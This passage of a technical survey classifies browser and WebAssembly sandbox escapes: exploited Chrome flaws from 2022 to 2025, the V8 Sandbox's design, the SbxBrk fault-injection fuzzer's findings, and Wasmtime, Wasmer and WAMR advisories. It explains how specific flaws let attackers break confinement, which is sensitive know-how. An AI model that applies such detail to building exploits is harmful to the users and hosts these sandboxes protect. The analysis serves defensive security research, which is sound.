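Attackers use very few of the flaws that Chrome's developers fix. The June update that patched CVE-2026-11645 fixed 74 flaws, and the September update that patched CVE-2026-87491 fixed 230. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 353 security fixes in one October release, and *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update* (Arntz, 2026) reports 229 in a December release. The year's eight exploited flaws equal less than 1 percent of the number fixed in these four updates.

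Much of the total reflects how hard people are searching for flaws. The October list credits one critical flaw to an Anthropic researcher assisted by the AI model Claude, and another to OpenAI's Codex Security. Severity ratings also don't reliably predict which flaws attackers will use. Google rated CVE-2026-87491 only medium, but attackers were already using it.

### The second stage

Published accounts describe the causes of eight flaws that attackers used to escape a browser's sandbox between 2022 and 2025. Where a flaw's origin is doubtful, the second possible origin is in brackets.

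| Flaw | Where the fault was | Route out | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-4135 | Chrome's graphics code | Graphics | Mechanism (host interface) |
| CVE-2024-4671 | Visuals, a privileged part of Chrome | Graphics | Mechanism (host interface) |
| CVE-2025-27038 | Qualcomm's graphics library | Graphics | Mechanism (host interface) |
| CVE-2025-6558 | Library for Mali graphics chips | Graphics | Mechanism (host interface) |
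| CVE-2025-14174 | ANGLE, Chrome's graphics translation layer | Graphics | Mechanism (host interface) |
| CVE-2025-2783 | Chrome's message system on Windows | Messages between Chrome's processes | Host interface |
| CVE-2025-48543 | Android Runtime | Message to an Android service | Host interface (mechanism) |
| CVE-2024-49039 | Windows Task Scheduler component | Call to a Windows service | Policy (host interface) |

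#### Graphics code

To draw complex graphics on a web page, the renderer has to send commands to a separate GPU process, which runs the code for the graphics chip. That code is large and fast, and much of it comes from the chip's manufacturer.

INCIBE's *CVE-2022-4135* (2022) describes that flaw as a heap buffer overflow in Chrome's graphics code, which an attacker who had already taken over the renderer could use to escape the sandbox. SentinelOne, a security company, attributes it to a faulty bounds check, which let an attacker send crafted data that made the component write past the end of a buffer. CVE-2024-4671, the second half of the 2024 attack that Zero Day Engineering examined, was a use-after-free. Zero Day Engineering estimated that someone experienced in attacking Chrome could rebuild the whole exploit in about a week.

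Charrier and colleagues explain three graphics escapes from 2025. On phones with Qualcomm chips, a specific sequence of commands from a web page caused a use-after-free in Qualcomm's library. On Apple devices, ANGLE gave the graphics driver the wrong size for a buffer, and the driver then accessed memory past the buffer's end.

In the third case, a page could change the size of a buffer while the library for Mali chips was still using it, and the library wrote out of bounds. Google fixed this by making ANGLE refuse that sequence of commands and did not change the library. The fault can be attributed to either the library or ANGLE, but either way it is a missing check.

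The table counts these five as mechanism errors, with host interface error as the second reading, as with the flaws in Java's image library.

On the first reading of the graphics flaws, the eight flaws divide into five mechanism errors, two host interface errors and one policy error. On the second, all five mechanism errors count as host interface errors, which brings that total to seven.

#### Messages to other processes

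CVE-2025-2783 is the clearest confused deputy of the eight. Windows programs refer to open files, threads and other objects by numbers called handles. The meaning of some negative handles depends on who uses them. For example, −2 stands for the current thread of whichever process uses it. Chrome's message system did not properly check for this value. An attacker who controlled a renderer could manipulate messages so that the special handle came back to the renderer and gave it access to more privileged processes. The attacker then injected code into one of them.

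According to Codekeeper, attackers used this flaw against Russian targets in March 2025, in a campaign called Operation ForumTroll, to install spyware called LeetAgent.

The Android flaw resembles the serialization attacks on Java. Attackers could make Android Runtime, which runs apps, rebuild stored objects from classes that should never have objects, such as abstract classes, which serve only as templates for other classes. This caused a use-after-free. From the renderer, the attackers hid such an object in a notification and sent it to system_server, an Android service with system-level rights. When the service unpacked the notification, the attackers could run their own code there. The earliest fault is that the runtime failed to reject an invalid object from an untrusted source, much as Java's AtomicReferenceArray accepted the wrong kind of array.

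#### The kernel

None of the eight escapes went straight from the renderer to the kernel, but attackers often exploit a kernel flaw next. An attacker who takes over Chrome's GPU process has left the renderer but still does not control the phone. Attackers followed CVE-2022-4135, CVE-2025-27038 and CVE-2025-6558 with kernel flaws. The flaw used after CVE-2025-27038 was in Qualcomm's graphics driver, and the one used after CVE-2025-6558 was in Linux's timers.

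Charrier and colleagues point out that each of the five escapes from 2025 depended on a particular operating system or piece of hardware, whereas three older flaws, from 2021 and 2023, were not tied to one platform. If this change lasts, browser makers will find it harder to prevent escapes on their own, because the faulty code will often belong to a chip maker or an operating system.

#### Wrong rules

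Only CVE-2024-49039 looks like a policy error. Attackers used it with a Firefox flaw, CVE-2024-9680, against users of Firefox and Tor Browser. CyberInsider reports that it let them escape the sandbox and gain SYSTEM rights, the highest ordinary level on Windows. The ogwilliam blog's summary of Google's 2024 review places the fault in the access-control lists of a Windows Task Scheduler component. These lists state who may use a service, so if they allowed callers they should have blocked, Windows correctly enforced a wrong rule. The summary is only a line long, though, and the flaw would be a host interface error if the problem was that the service did too much for its callers.

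The faulty rule in that case was part of Windows. None of the eight attacks relied on a renderer policy that a browser's developers had made too permissive. Java was different because anyone could write a policy, and many people granted every permission. A few specialists write the renderer's rules for each operating system, and the same rules then run on a huge number of computers, so mistakes in them are more likely to be found.

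Faulty permission checks are still common in Chrome. Of the 51 flaws that Google (2026) rated low severity in its September 2026 release, it labeled 16 as missing or incorrect authorization and one as a confused deputy in the full-screen display code. About eight are memory errors. The V8 flaw was the only one in the release that Google knew attackers were using. Part of the reason is probably that the low-rated flaws give an attacker very little, whereas a memory error in the right place can give control of a process.

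### What the counts leave out

Google's reviews can count only detected attacks, so the fall in browser zero-days may reflect better defenses or attackers hiding better. Charrier and colleagues suspect both, but the figures can't show how much each contributed. Google also revises its counts for past years as more attacks come to light. Its 2024 count for business software and equipment rose from 33 zero-days in the previous review to 36 in the latest.

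Detection also depends heavily on Google, whose Threat Analysis Group discovered six of the eight Chrome zero-days of 2025, according to Codekeeper. Google has more reason than anyone to look for attacks on Chrome and more data to search, so attacks on other browsers may be easier to miss.

Mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute the rise in part to attacks that need three flaws instead of two, which raise the count, and to researchers recovering more complete sets of exploits than before.

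Zero-day counts leave out attacks that use flaws after a fix is available. According to GitHub's post, attackers can often work out how to exploit a V8 flaw fairly quickly by studying the patch. In the campaign that Project Zero uncovered, one exploit for CVE-2020-6418 appeared on the attackers' Android server only after Google had fixed the flaw. Most of the malware that used Java flaws also relied on old ones, so zero-day counts probably understate how much ordinary users are exposed to known flaws.

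Attackers also choose their targets by what they can gain. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments and other customers, than to traditional state espionage groups. The vendors' customers want the contents of particular people's phones, and a browser is one way to get them. That year, 48 percent of zero-days were in business products such as firewalls and remote-access systems, which often give attackers direct access to a company's network.

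The kind of flaw attackers use varies with the target. Memory corruption accounted for only about 35 percent of all 90 zero-days. In business products, attackers could often insert commands into a system's input or skip its login, which is simpler and more reliable than corrupting memory. Memory corruption is therefore prominent in browser attacks partly because browsers offer few easier openings. A newer or less carefully built sandbox may well fail in simpler ways.

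When a target has no sandbox, attackers don't need a second stage. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious images, apparently sent over WhatsApp, that exploited CVE-2025-21042, a memory corruption flaw in a Samsung image library. A Samsung service opened the images with its own full rights instead of passing them to a confined process, so this one flaw gave the attackers access to every photo and video in the phone's media store. Google has not confirmed that attackers used the flaw before a fix existed.

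## Testing V8's inner sandbox by injecting faults

The attack on Samsung phones needed only one flaw because nothing confined the image library. Chrome already confines its renderer, and V8's developers built an extra barrier inside the renderer, called the V8 Sandbox. They designed it assuming that attackers would keep corrupting V8's heap through flaws like the one in the parcel example.

*The V8 Heap Sandbox* (Groß, 2024) describes a typical attack in which the attacker corrupts the heap, gains the ability to read and write any memory in the process, and then runs code in the renderer. The V8 Sandbox is supposed to block the second step.

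### Software-based fault isolation

The usual way to separate two pieces of software is to run them in different processes, so that neither can access the other's memory. But processes have to communicate by exchanging messages, which is too slow for components that interact constantly. Software-based fault isolation instead runs both pieces in one process, gives each its own part of memory, called a fault domain, and uses software to keep each piece's memory accesses inside its domain.

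Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025), in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, trace the first software-based fault isolation scheme to Wahbe and colleagues in 1993. That scheme identified a domain by the first bits of a memory address and added a check before every write or jump that it could not prove safe. On Intel-style processors, where instructions vary in length, a program could jump into the middle of an instruction and skip the check. Later researchers solved this by aligning instructions in fixed-size chunks.

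Google used the technique in Native Client, which ran machine code in web pages until WebAssembly replaced it. Firefox applies the technique to some of its own libraries. It compiles its font and XML parsers to WebAssembly, so a memory error in a parser should stay in that parser's linear memory.

A JavaScript engine is much harder to separate from its browser than a font parser is. V8's developers put most of the heap in one domain and everything else in the other, including the stack, the memory used by V8's C++ code and the compiled machine code. They changed what heap objects may contain instead of adding a check to every write.

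### Why an offset cannot name host memory

An array buffer is a heap object that records where a block of data starts and how long the block is. Without the V8 Sandbox, the start is stored as a full 64-bit memory address. An attacker who can overwrite that address can point the buffer at any memory in the process, then read or change that memory with ordinary JavaScript.

The V8 Sandbox reserves one terabyte of addresses and keeps the heap and most buffers inside that range. The reservation uses up addresses, not physical memory, but it requires a 64-bit system. The array buffer holds a 40-bit offset from the start of the range instead of a pointer. Forty bits can represent 2⁴⁰ values, one for each byte in the range, so an attacker who changes the offset can only choose another place inside it.

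An attacker might try to store an offset that is too large. The V8 team describes the conversion from offset to address as a shift followed by an addition, and the shift discards the excess. In a decimal example, suppose the range has 1,000 addresses starting at 52,000, and each field holds five digits. V8 drops the last two digits and adds the rest to 52,000. If the attacker writes 71,430, V8 computes the address 52,714. Even 99,999 gives 52,999, the last address in the range.

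V8 also limits the buffer's length to 32 GB. A buffer that started at the end of the range could still extend 32 GB past it, so these limits work only if V8 keeps those addresses free of anything an attacker could use.

Some heap objects must refer to objects outside the sandbox, such as those belonging to the browser. For these references, V8 stores an index into a table that is also outside the sandbox. Each table entry holds the real pointer and its object's type, which V8 checks on every access. An attacker who changes the index can therefore reach only another object of the same type. Windows handles work similarly. *V8 Sandbox* (Groß, writing as saelo, 2022) sums up the design as turning every raw pointer on the heap into either an offset or a table index.

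Some of V8's objects, such as the bytecode its interpreter runs, are too sensitive to leave where an attacker could change them. V8 keeps them in a separate "trusted space" outside the sandbox and reaches them through another table. All these changes slow typical workloads by about 1 percent or less.

The sandbox's designers acknowledge that its offsets and tables would not stop miscompiled code from writing directly to the stack. The design relies on V8's compilers and runtime working almost exclusively on heap objects, so that any corruption starts on the heap.

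### Where the barrier can fail

V8's C++ functions are trusted code that runs outside the sandbox with access to the whole process, but they constantly read heap objects that an attacker may have changed.

The V8 team gives the example of a function that lists an object's properties. It reads the total number of properties and makes a list of that length outside the sandbox, then reads how many properties the object itself stores and copies that many names into the list. Normally the second number can't exceed the first, but both are integers on the heap, so an attacker can change one of them and make the function write past the end of its list. The function therefore needs an explicit check that would have been pointless before the sandbox existed.

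The offsets and tables work correctly in this example, but the attacker still gets the function to make the forbidden write, much as applets got Java's library classes to load restricted classes for them.

According to the readme in V8's source code, the developers assume that an attacker can change any memory inside the sandbox at any moment, even while trusted code is using it. They also assume that the attacker can read memory outside it, for example through processor side channels. The sandbox is therefore meant to prevent only writes outside it, and reads don't count as escapes. Some writes outside it don't count either, such as those that always land in an area set aside to trap them.

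V8 includes a test interface that gives a script this control over sandbox memory, so researchers can test the V8 Sandbox without first exploiting a real flaw in V8.

### How SbxBrk injects faults

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Ordinary fuzzers alter the JavaScript, which is a good way to find flaws that corrupt V8's heap but rarely shows what happens after the corruption. Bars and colleagues built a fuzzer called SbxBrk that instead alters the data V8 reads from the sandbox while the script runs.

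The researchers compiled V8 with a call added before each instruction that might read sandbox memory. They skipped reads that only touch the stack or global variables, which an attacker is not supposed to control. This cut the number of instrumented reads in the C++ code from about 1.43 million to 742,000. They instrumented every read in the machine code that V8 itself generates.

At each of these points, SbxBrk checks whether the address is inside the sandbox. If it is, SbxBrk flips some bits of the value stored there, writes the result back and lets V8 continue. Later reads get the same altered value unless something changes it again. Most alterations are small, because V8's own checks are likely to reject a wildly wrong value.

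The fuzzer starts with no alterations and then tries random ones, keeping those that make V8 run code it hadn't reached before. Without this feedback, SbxBrk found no security bugs in ten three-day runs. It also found none when Bars and colleagues let it alter data during V8's startup, which involves 193,639 reads from the sandbox before the script's first line runs. Most of the runs probably broke V8 before they reached anything worth testing.

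To detect violations, the researchers used AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't, and a V8 setting that ignores errors that don't affect the sandbox. They switched off AddressSanitizer's reports of out-of-bounds reads, which Google doesn't treat as security flaws in this context. In at least two cases, AddressSanitizer would otherwise have stopped the program at a harmless read just before a dangerous write.

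For comparison, the researchers extended Fuzzilli, Google's JavaScript fuzzer, so that its scripts could call V8's test interface and corrupt memory. In ten runs of three days on 384 processor threads, the extended Fuzzilli found one bug and SbxBrk found six, including that one. SbxBrk also reached 16 percent more code. The researchers admit that the extended Fuzzilli was a weak competitor, because the extension was only about 350 lines. Still, the result suggests that the bugs weren't so obvious that any fuzzer would have found them.

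### Nineteen bugs by cause

Longer runs brought the total to 19 bugs. (The paper's text gives the number of later bugs as 10, but its list contains 13.) Google fixed 17 and marked the other two as duplicates of existing reports. The groups below are based on the short descriptions in the paper's list.

| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted code accepted an impossible length or number | 7 | Converting a string with a falsified length to a large integer overflowed a buffer on the stack |
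| A value changed while trusted code was using it | 6 | Sorting an array whose length changed partway through |
| Trusted code accepted a category number that does not exist | 4 | A message type outside the defined list |
| Trusted code used memory after releasing it | 2 | Saving an error object that contained a string of a particular length |

In 17 of the 19 cases, trusted code used a value from the sandbox without checking it, or checked it and then used it without detecting that it had changed. The two use-after-free bugs may have had the same cause, but their descriptions are too short to tell.

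The sorting bug is a "double fetch", in which code reads the same value twice and treats the two results as equal. V8's function read the array's length, and for some arrays it then copied the data to a new buffer outside the sandbox. It read the length again to size the buffer, but used the first reading as the number of elements to sort. If the length was 1,000 at the first reading and 10 at the second, the function would sort 1,000 elements in a buffer with room for 10, overwriting the memory after it.

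Checking the length would not have fixed this bug, because each value read could be valid by itself. The function has to read the length once and keep its own copy outside the sandbox. An attacker can use a second thread to change memory between reads, and Bars and colleagues triggered double-fetch bugs this way.

The nonexistent categories involve enums, types that allow only a fixed list of values, which the program stores as numbers. Suppose a function handles only categories 0, 1 and 2. If the attacker stores 7, the function ends without returning a proper result, and under the C++ standard the program may then do anything. After the researchers reported these bugs, Google opened a general task to harden this kind of code.

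One bug was present only in some compiled versions of V8. A function wrote a table index to sandbox memory and then used it. With normal optimization, the compiler would probably keep the index in a processor register, where an attacker can't reach it. Without optimization, the program read the index back from the sandbox, so an attacker could replace it first. Bars and colleagues found the bug in an unoptimized build, which users are unlikely to run, but a new compiler version or a small code change could expose the same mistake. When they compiled V8 with two compiler versions from six months apart, about 2.8 percent of the source lines that read memory produced a different number of reads. A reviewer who looks only at the source code therefore can't be certain where trusted code reads from the sandbox.

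A missing bounds check counts as a mechanism error under the convention applied to Java's image library and to browser graphics code, with host interface error as the second reading. I would give the second reading more weight here because the researchers did not report a failure of the offsets themselves. The faults were mostly in ordinary services, such as sorting, comparing and converting text, which performed operations for the attacker that the attacker could not perform directly.

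### What fault injection can show

The experiment starts from a heap the attacker already controls. It can show which parts of V8 would fail at that point, but not how often attackers get there or which weak points they use. The V8 team wrote in 2024 that recent V8 exploits already had to get past the sandbox, because it had been on by default in Chrome on 64-bit systems for about two years. The team did not say how many such exploits there were or which flaws the attackers used.

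Where faults are injected also affects which causes are found. SbxBrk only changes data on its way from the sandbox to V8's code, so the bugs it finds are in code that mishandles such data. It would miss a compiler bug that produces code that writes outside the heap without any corrupted input. The 19 bugs are good evidence that trusted code often fails to check what it reads, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all V8 Sandbox flaws has this cause.

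The V8 team provided some independent support in 2024, when it said that nearly all the violations known at the time were simple memory errors such as missing bounds checks, though it warned that the data were very limited. The team found this encouraging because memory-safe languages and hardened libraries can prevent such errors, unlike compiler errors. Most of the 19 bugs were also simple memory errors.

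SbxBrk could also miss some of the bugs it looks for. It doesn't alter the scripts, so it can only test functions they already call. AddressSanitizer can miss a bad write that lands inside another valid object. The 19 bugs SbxBrk found therefore don't indicate how many remain.

### Later changes and Chrome's rewards

Similar flaws have continued to appear. *V8 Sandbox Bypass* (saelo, 2026) describes one in V8's arithmetic for very large integers. A fast multiplication routine could corrupt memory if its inputs changed during the calculation, and one function that called it kept temporary data inside the sandbox. V8's developers moved that data outside the sandbox, then had to make the same repair to the division code, which had the same problem.

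The V8 team would like the processor to enforce part of the boundary. V8 would switch modes when entering or leaving sandboxed code, so that the processor blocks access to outside memory while that code runs. In 2024 the team said no suitable hardware feature was available, so the sandbox was purely software. V8's source code includes files for hardware support in version 13.4 but not in 12.2, and the *SandboxHardwareSupport Class Reference* still labels the feature experimental in version 14.1.

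Cloudflare runs customers' code on V8 and, according to its *Safe in the sandbox*, has added its own protection using memory protection keys, a processor feature that controls access to groups of memory pages.

Hardware support should help most against miscompiled code that writes outside the sandbox directly. It would probably not have stopped the sorting bug, because the C++ function that made the bad write needs access to memory outside the sandbox. V8's developers have also added a simple verifier that checks whether bytecode is safe to run. In the abstract of a January 2026 keynote on the V8 Sandbox, Groß named hardware support and code validation as possible next steps.

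Chrome's reward program began paying for V8 Sandbox bypasses in April 2024. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* of November 2024, a researcher could earn $5,000 for corrupting memory outside the sandbox and $20,000 for a controlled write there. Researchers had to demonstrate the bypass with V8's test interface. Google said it did not yet consider the V8 Sandbox a full security boundary, and it accordingly paid less for these bypasses than for running code in the renderer (up to $55,000) or escaping from the renderer (up to $250,000).

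After AI tools produced a surge of reports, Google responded in spring 2026 by cutting the base reward for memory errors in Chrome to $500, with higher payments for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* adds that Google would phase out bonuses for demonstrating arbitrary memory access or code execution. In October, Google quadrupled the base reward (Kovacs 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). It is now $2,000, with up to $20,000 for high-impact bugs (Gangwar 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*).

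It is unclear whether the 2024 reward amounts for V8 Sandbox bypasses still apply after these changes. If Google lowered them, fewer researchers may look for bypasses, and a fall in reports would be weak evidence that the sandbox had improved.

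## Bug reports and advisories from WebAssembly runtimes

V8's developers had to add a sandbox to a heap full of raw pointers. WebAssembly's designers avoided that problem by giving guest programs no way to express a host address. Outside browsers, standalone runtimes have to enforce this restriction in machine code. Popular runtimes include Wasmtime and Wasmer, both written in Rust, and the WebAssembly Micro Runtime (WAMR), written in C and C++. Their bug reports and advisories are the best record of how this confinement fails.

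### How a runtime confines a module

Before a module runs, the runtime validates it by checking that each instruction will receive values of the types it requires and that every jump and call has a target in the module. *DiffSpec* (2024), which generates tests for validators, describes this step as protection for the host. After validation, the runtime's compiler translates the module into machine code.

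The guest's addresses start at zero, at the beginning of its linear memory. The runtime adds the memory's real starting address, called the base, to every address the guest uses. It also has to stop any access past the end of the memory.

Calls through pointers need separate protection, because a corrupted pointer could otherwise make the processor jump to any address. In WebAssembly, such a pointer is a number that selects an entry in a table of functions, and the guest cannot overwrite this table by writing to linear memory. Each entry records the function's argument and return types, and the runtime stops the guest if these differ from what the caller expects.

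Apart from computing, a module can do only what its imported host functions allow, which *WADE* (2026) calls having no ambient access to the environment. *WADE* also notes that C and C++ programs keep their memory errors when compiled to WebAssembly, and that attacks inside the module can be easier because the stack and heap are at predictable locations. An attacker who exploits such an error controls the module and can use its imported functions.

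The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of host functions for files, clocks, network connections and other system services. A host usually grants file access one directory at a time, by opening the directory in advance and giving the guest a number that stands for it. The guest names files relative to that directory, and the WASI function has to refuse any name that leads outside it. Because the function runs with the rights of the host process, it could easily become a confused deputy.

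### Why one wrong address defeats the guard region

A WebAssembly program reads or writes memory at an address that is the sum of an index, which the program computes as it runs, and an offset, which is a constant in the instruction. To read one field of a record, for example, a program would use the record's position as the index and the field's distance from the start of the record as the offset.

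A memory access in 32-bit WebAssembly adds a base address to a constant offset. Each can be as large as 4,294,967,295, so their sum can reach 8,589,934,590, which takes 33 bits to write. Linear memory can be at most 4 GB (2³² bytes), so a valid module can try to access an address almost twice as high as the end of the largest possible memory.

The runtime could compare every address with the memory's current length, but that adds work to every access. The usual alternative is a guard region. The runtime reserves slightly more than 8 GB of addresses for each guest and leaves everything past the end of the guest's memory unmapped, with no physical memory behind it. Any address the guest can form then falls either in its own memory or in the unmapped part. Accessing the unmapped part makes the processor raise a fault and the runtime stop the guest, so the compiled code doesn't need to check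 addresses.

In 2023, Wasmtime by default reserved 6 GB per guest instead of 8 GB. This covered 4 GB of memory and offsets up to 2 GB, and the compiler added an explicit check for larger offsets. For a four-byte read, the largest offset that needed no check was 2,147,483,644. Adding the largest index gives the address 6,442,450,939, just inside the 6 GB.

All this depends on the compiler calculating the address correctly. GitLab's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023) describes an error in how Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, calculated addresses on x86-64 processors, which most PCs and servers use. Programs often multiply an index by 8, for instance to find an item in a list of 8-byte numbers. WebAssembly does this in 32 bits and drops any bits that don't fit. Cranelift saved an instruction by having the processor multiply by 8 as part of the memory access. But the processor does this in 64 bits and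 keeps the extra bits, which produced a 35-bit address instead of a 33-bit one.

| | Largest index after multiplying by 8 | Largest offset without a check | Farthest address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 4,294,967,288 | 2,147,483,644 | 6,442,450,932 (within 6 GB) |
| Cranelift's code | 34,359,738,360 | 2,147,483,644 | 36,507,222,004 (about 34 GB) |

According to the advisory on GitHub, a malicious module could therefore read and write memory from 6 GB to about 34 GB past the base. The contents of that range depend on how the host arranged its memory, and could include another customer's data on a server that runs many customers' modules in one process. The fix removed the translation rules that combined the multiplication with the access. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023) adds that Cranelift's code for 64-bit ARM processors was not affected.

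V8's inner sandbox is safe partly because it discards excess bits when it converts an offset to an address. This flaw came from keeping those bits. The module was valid, the guard region was in place and the rules were right, so this is a clear mechanism error.

Explicit checks don't prevent this kind of mistake either if the compiler calculates the address one way for the check and another way for the access. The Wasmtime project disclosed such a flaw in April 2026.

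### What the bug trackers contain

Most of what researchers know about faults in these runtimes comes from public bug reports. Zhang, Cao and colleagues collected 903 GitHub issues from Wasmer, Wasmtime and WAMR in May 2022 for *Characterizing and Detecting WebAssembly Runtime Bugs* (2023), the largest such study of runtimes covered here. They kept 311 after discarding issues that had no definite answer or had nothing to do with running modules, such as installation problems. Two of the researchers sorted the bugs by hand into 31 categories and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of about 0.92.

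| Part of the runtime | Bugs | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the compiled module | 120 | 38.6% | Loading modules, managing memory, calling host functions |
| Compiling to machine code | 119 | 38.3% | Wrong machine code, or none |
| WASI | 54 | 17.4% | File operations |
| Extra tools | 18 | 5.8% | Command-line options |

Some of these bugs do not let a program escape the sandbox, so the reports do not show that mechanism errors outnumber host interface errors by more than four to one. Wasmer's compiler returned −1 instead of 4 when a program rotated the bits of 4 by zero places, but the wrong answer stayed inside the module. Wasmer also failed to rename a file through WASI, and its validator rejected a module that asked for 65,536 pages of memory, the most the standard allows. Both of these bugs made the sandbox too strict.

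The study's categories don't separate security flaws from other bugs, so its totals can't show how many security flaws there were. Results from testing tools give a better idea. *RGFuzz* uses translation rules from Wasmtime's compiler to generate test modules and compares how different engines run them. It found 20 new bugs in six engines, one of which received a CVE. *WASIT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested WASI in six runtimes and found 48 bugs, three of which received CVEs. Together, about 6 percent of the bugs found by the two tools received CVEs. If the rate were similar among the 311 tracker bugs, fewer than 20 would be security flaws, too few and too hard to identify for their shares to mean much.

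The true number may be lower still, because people who find a security flaw often report it privately. In *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-11-11*, Crichton (2025) announced a security release six days ahead, gave only the highest severity of the flaws it would fix, and withheld the details until the fixed versions were out. Flaws that developers handle this way are unlikely to appear in a public tracker.

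Other studies are less directly relevant. *Issues and Their Causes in WebAssembly Applications* (Waseem and Das, 2023) sorts 385 GitHub issues and 354 Stack Overflow posts from people building WebAssembly applications. It also summarizes an earlier study, by Romano and colleagues, of 1,054 bugs in compilers that produce WebAssembly modules. Those compilers run on the developer's side, so a bug in one produces a faulty guest, which the runtime should confine like any other.

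Bug trackers show where runtimes are hard to build. Compilers have to support many processors, and WASI functions have to behave alike on Windows, macOS and Linux. Security flaws are therefore plausible in both, but only advisories show whether they occurred.

### Wasmtime's advisories, 2021 to 2025

Wasmtime has the most complete public list of advisories. GitLab lists 22 from 2021 to the end of 2025, and Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for wasmtime in cargo* adds one from 2021 about Cranelift. The table sorts these 23 by where the fault was. The severity ratings come from Ecosyste.ms, except one from RustSec's *Undefined Behavior in Rust runtime functions*. Two advisories have no rating in either source.

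| Where the fault was | Critical | High | Moderate | Low | No rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Rest of the runtime | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| WASI functions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Functions for the host program's own use | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 23 |

Eighteen of the 23 are mechanism errors, in the compiler or elsewhere in the runtime, and two are host interface errors. The remaining three, which fit none of the three origins well, are mistakes in functions that the host program calls. One such function wrote four bytes into a one-byte space. A guest can't trigger these mistakes unless the host's programmer uses the function in the dangerous way.

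Half of the compiler advisories describe wrong arithmetic results, such as an incorrect division. One of these, CVE-2023-41880, makes a vector instruction shift numbers incorrectly. *AndroWasm* (2026), a study of Android malware, cites it as an example of how a compiler bug can undermine WebAssembly's safety guarantees, but Ecosyste.ms rates its severity as low. It probably would not be a vulnerability under Wasmtime's present definition, which excludes wrong values that stay inside the sandbox. The other four compiler advisories are more serious because they involve memory that the guest should not have been able to access.

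The compiler does not enforce the boundary alone, and ten of the faults are elsewhere in the runtime. Three concern the pooling allocator, which prepares a fixed number of memory slots and reuses them for one guest after another. In one, an administrator who set the maximum memory to zero pages got slots without the unmapped region that the compiled code relied on. The compiler and allocator designs were each reasonable but incompatible. In another, which Ecosyste.ms rates as high severity, a new guest could see the initial memory contents of the slot's previous guest.

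Six advisories, more than a quarter of the total, concern externrefs, a later addition to WebAssembly that lets a guest hold a reference to a host object without looking inside it. They involve both the compiler and the rest of the runtime. The runtime must track which objects the guest still holds. In two cases Cranelift left out or mishandled the record needed for this, so the runtime could free an object still in use.

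The table contains no policy errors. Few could appear there, because an advisory describes a defect in a product, and nobody issues one when an administrator gives a guest access to the wrong directory. The exception is a bad rule that ships with the product.

### Escapes through the file system

OSV's *GHSA-4mq4-7rw3-vm5j* (2023) reports that WebAssembly programs running in Wasmer could access files outside the sandbox, and rates the flaw, CVE-2023-51661, 8.4 out of 10. Wiz's *CVE-2023-51661* attributes the flaw to Wasmer opening the current working directory to the guest by default, whereas other runtimes make the user grant each directory explicitly.

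A company that ran customers' modules with Wasmer could expose its own files without granting access to any of them. The earliest change that would fix this is a stricter default, so the flaw is a policy error, like HotJava's default permission to read the user's public web folder. MITRE's *Filesystem sandbox not enforced in wasmer-cli* (2023) classifies the flaw as improper access control, a category that would fit a host interface error equally well.

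CVE-2024-51745 resulted from Wasmtime's incomplete blocking of Windows device names. On Windows, certain file names, such as COM1, refer to devices instead of files in every directory. Wasmtime's WASI functions refused these names but, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-51745* (2024), did not block the versions with superscript digits, such as COM¹, that Windows also accepts. A guest with access to any directory could use those versions to reach devices. MITRE's *CVE-2024-51745* (2024) lists modems, printers and anything else connected to a serial or parallel port.

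This counts as a host interface error because the WASI function used the host's rights to open something the guest could not open itself. Someone who regards the list of forbidden names as a permission check would call it a mechanism error.

OSV's *CVE-2024-51745* (2024) rates the severity of this flaw 2.3 out of 10, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-34878 · Wasmtime · Wasmtime* (2024) rates it 10. The two use different versions of the scoring system, but they also differ on the facts. The lower score is for an attacker who needs some access beforehand and can do only limited damage, and the higher one is for an attacker who needs nothing beforehand and gains full control. Both are guesses about a typical host. An attack could do little harm to a server with no serial ports but might do a great deal to a factory controller. The severity columns above are therefore a rough guide at best.

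Hu and colleagues say WASI functions are hard to write because the specification describes each function in only a line or two, and because the functions have to be built from operating system calls that behave slightly differently on each system. WASI also changes quickly, with three versions in the six months before their paper. One developer of the WasmEdge runtime complained that the "filesystem-related parts in WASI spec are a nightmare".

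The testing tool WASIT makes the same series of WASI calls in several runtimes and compares the results. It keeps track of open files, so later calls can build on earlier ones. WASIT found two escapes through symbolic links, which are files that point to another path. In Wasmer on Linux and WAMR on Windows, a guest could use a link to get out of its directory because the function that opens files followed the link. The WAMR flaw had been there since version 1.0. Only two of the 48 bugs it found were in Wasmtime, and neither was an escape. WASIT can't find a mistake that every runtime makes in the same way, so the true number of bugs may be higher.

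There are four published file-system escapes (the default directory, the device names and the two symbolic links), the same as the number of Wasmtime compiler advisories that involve forbidden memory. The comparison is loose because it leaves out compiler flaws in Wasmer and WAMR. Still, the 23 Wasmtime advisories alone clearly understate how often the host interface fails across runtimes, because Wasmtime seems to have handled files better than its competitors.

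It may also have been examined less thoroughly than its compiler. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance* counts 6 vulnerabilities for the organization behind Wasmtime in 2025 and 65 in 2026 by mid-November. One vulnerability from October 2026 let a guest with write access to any directory use a symbolic link with a trailing slash to reach any file the host could access, on macOS and some Linux systems.

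### No known attacks

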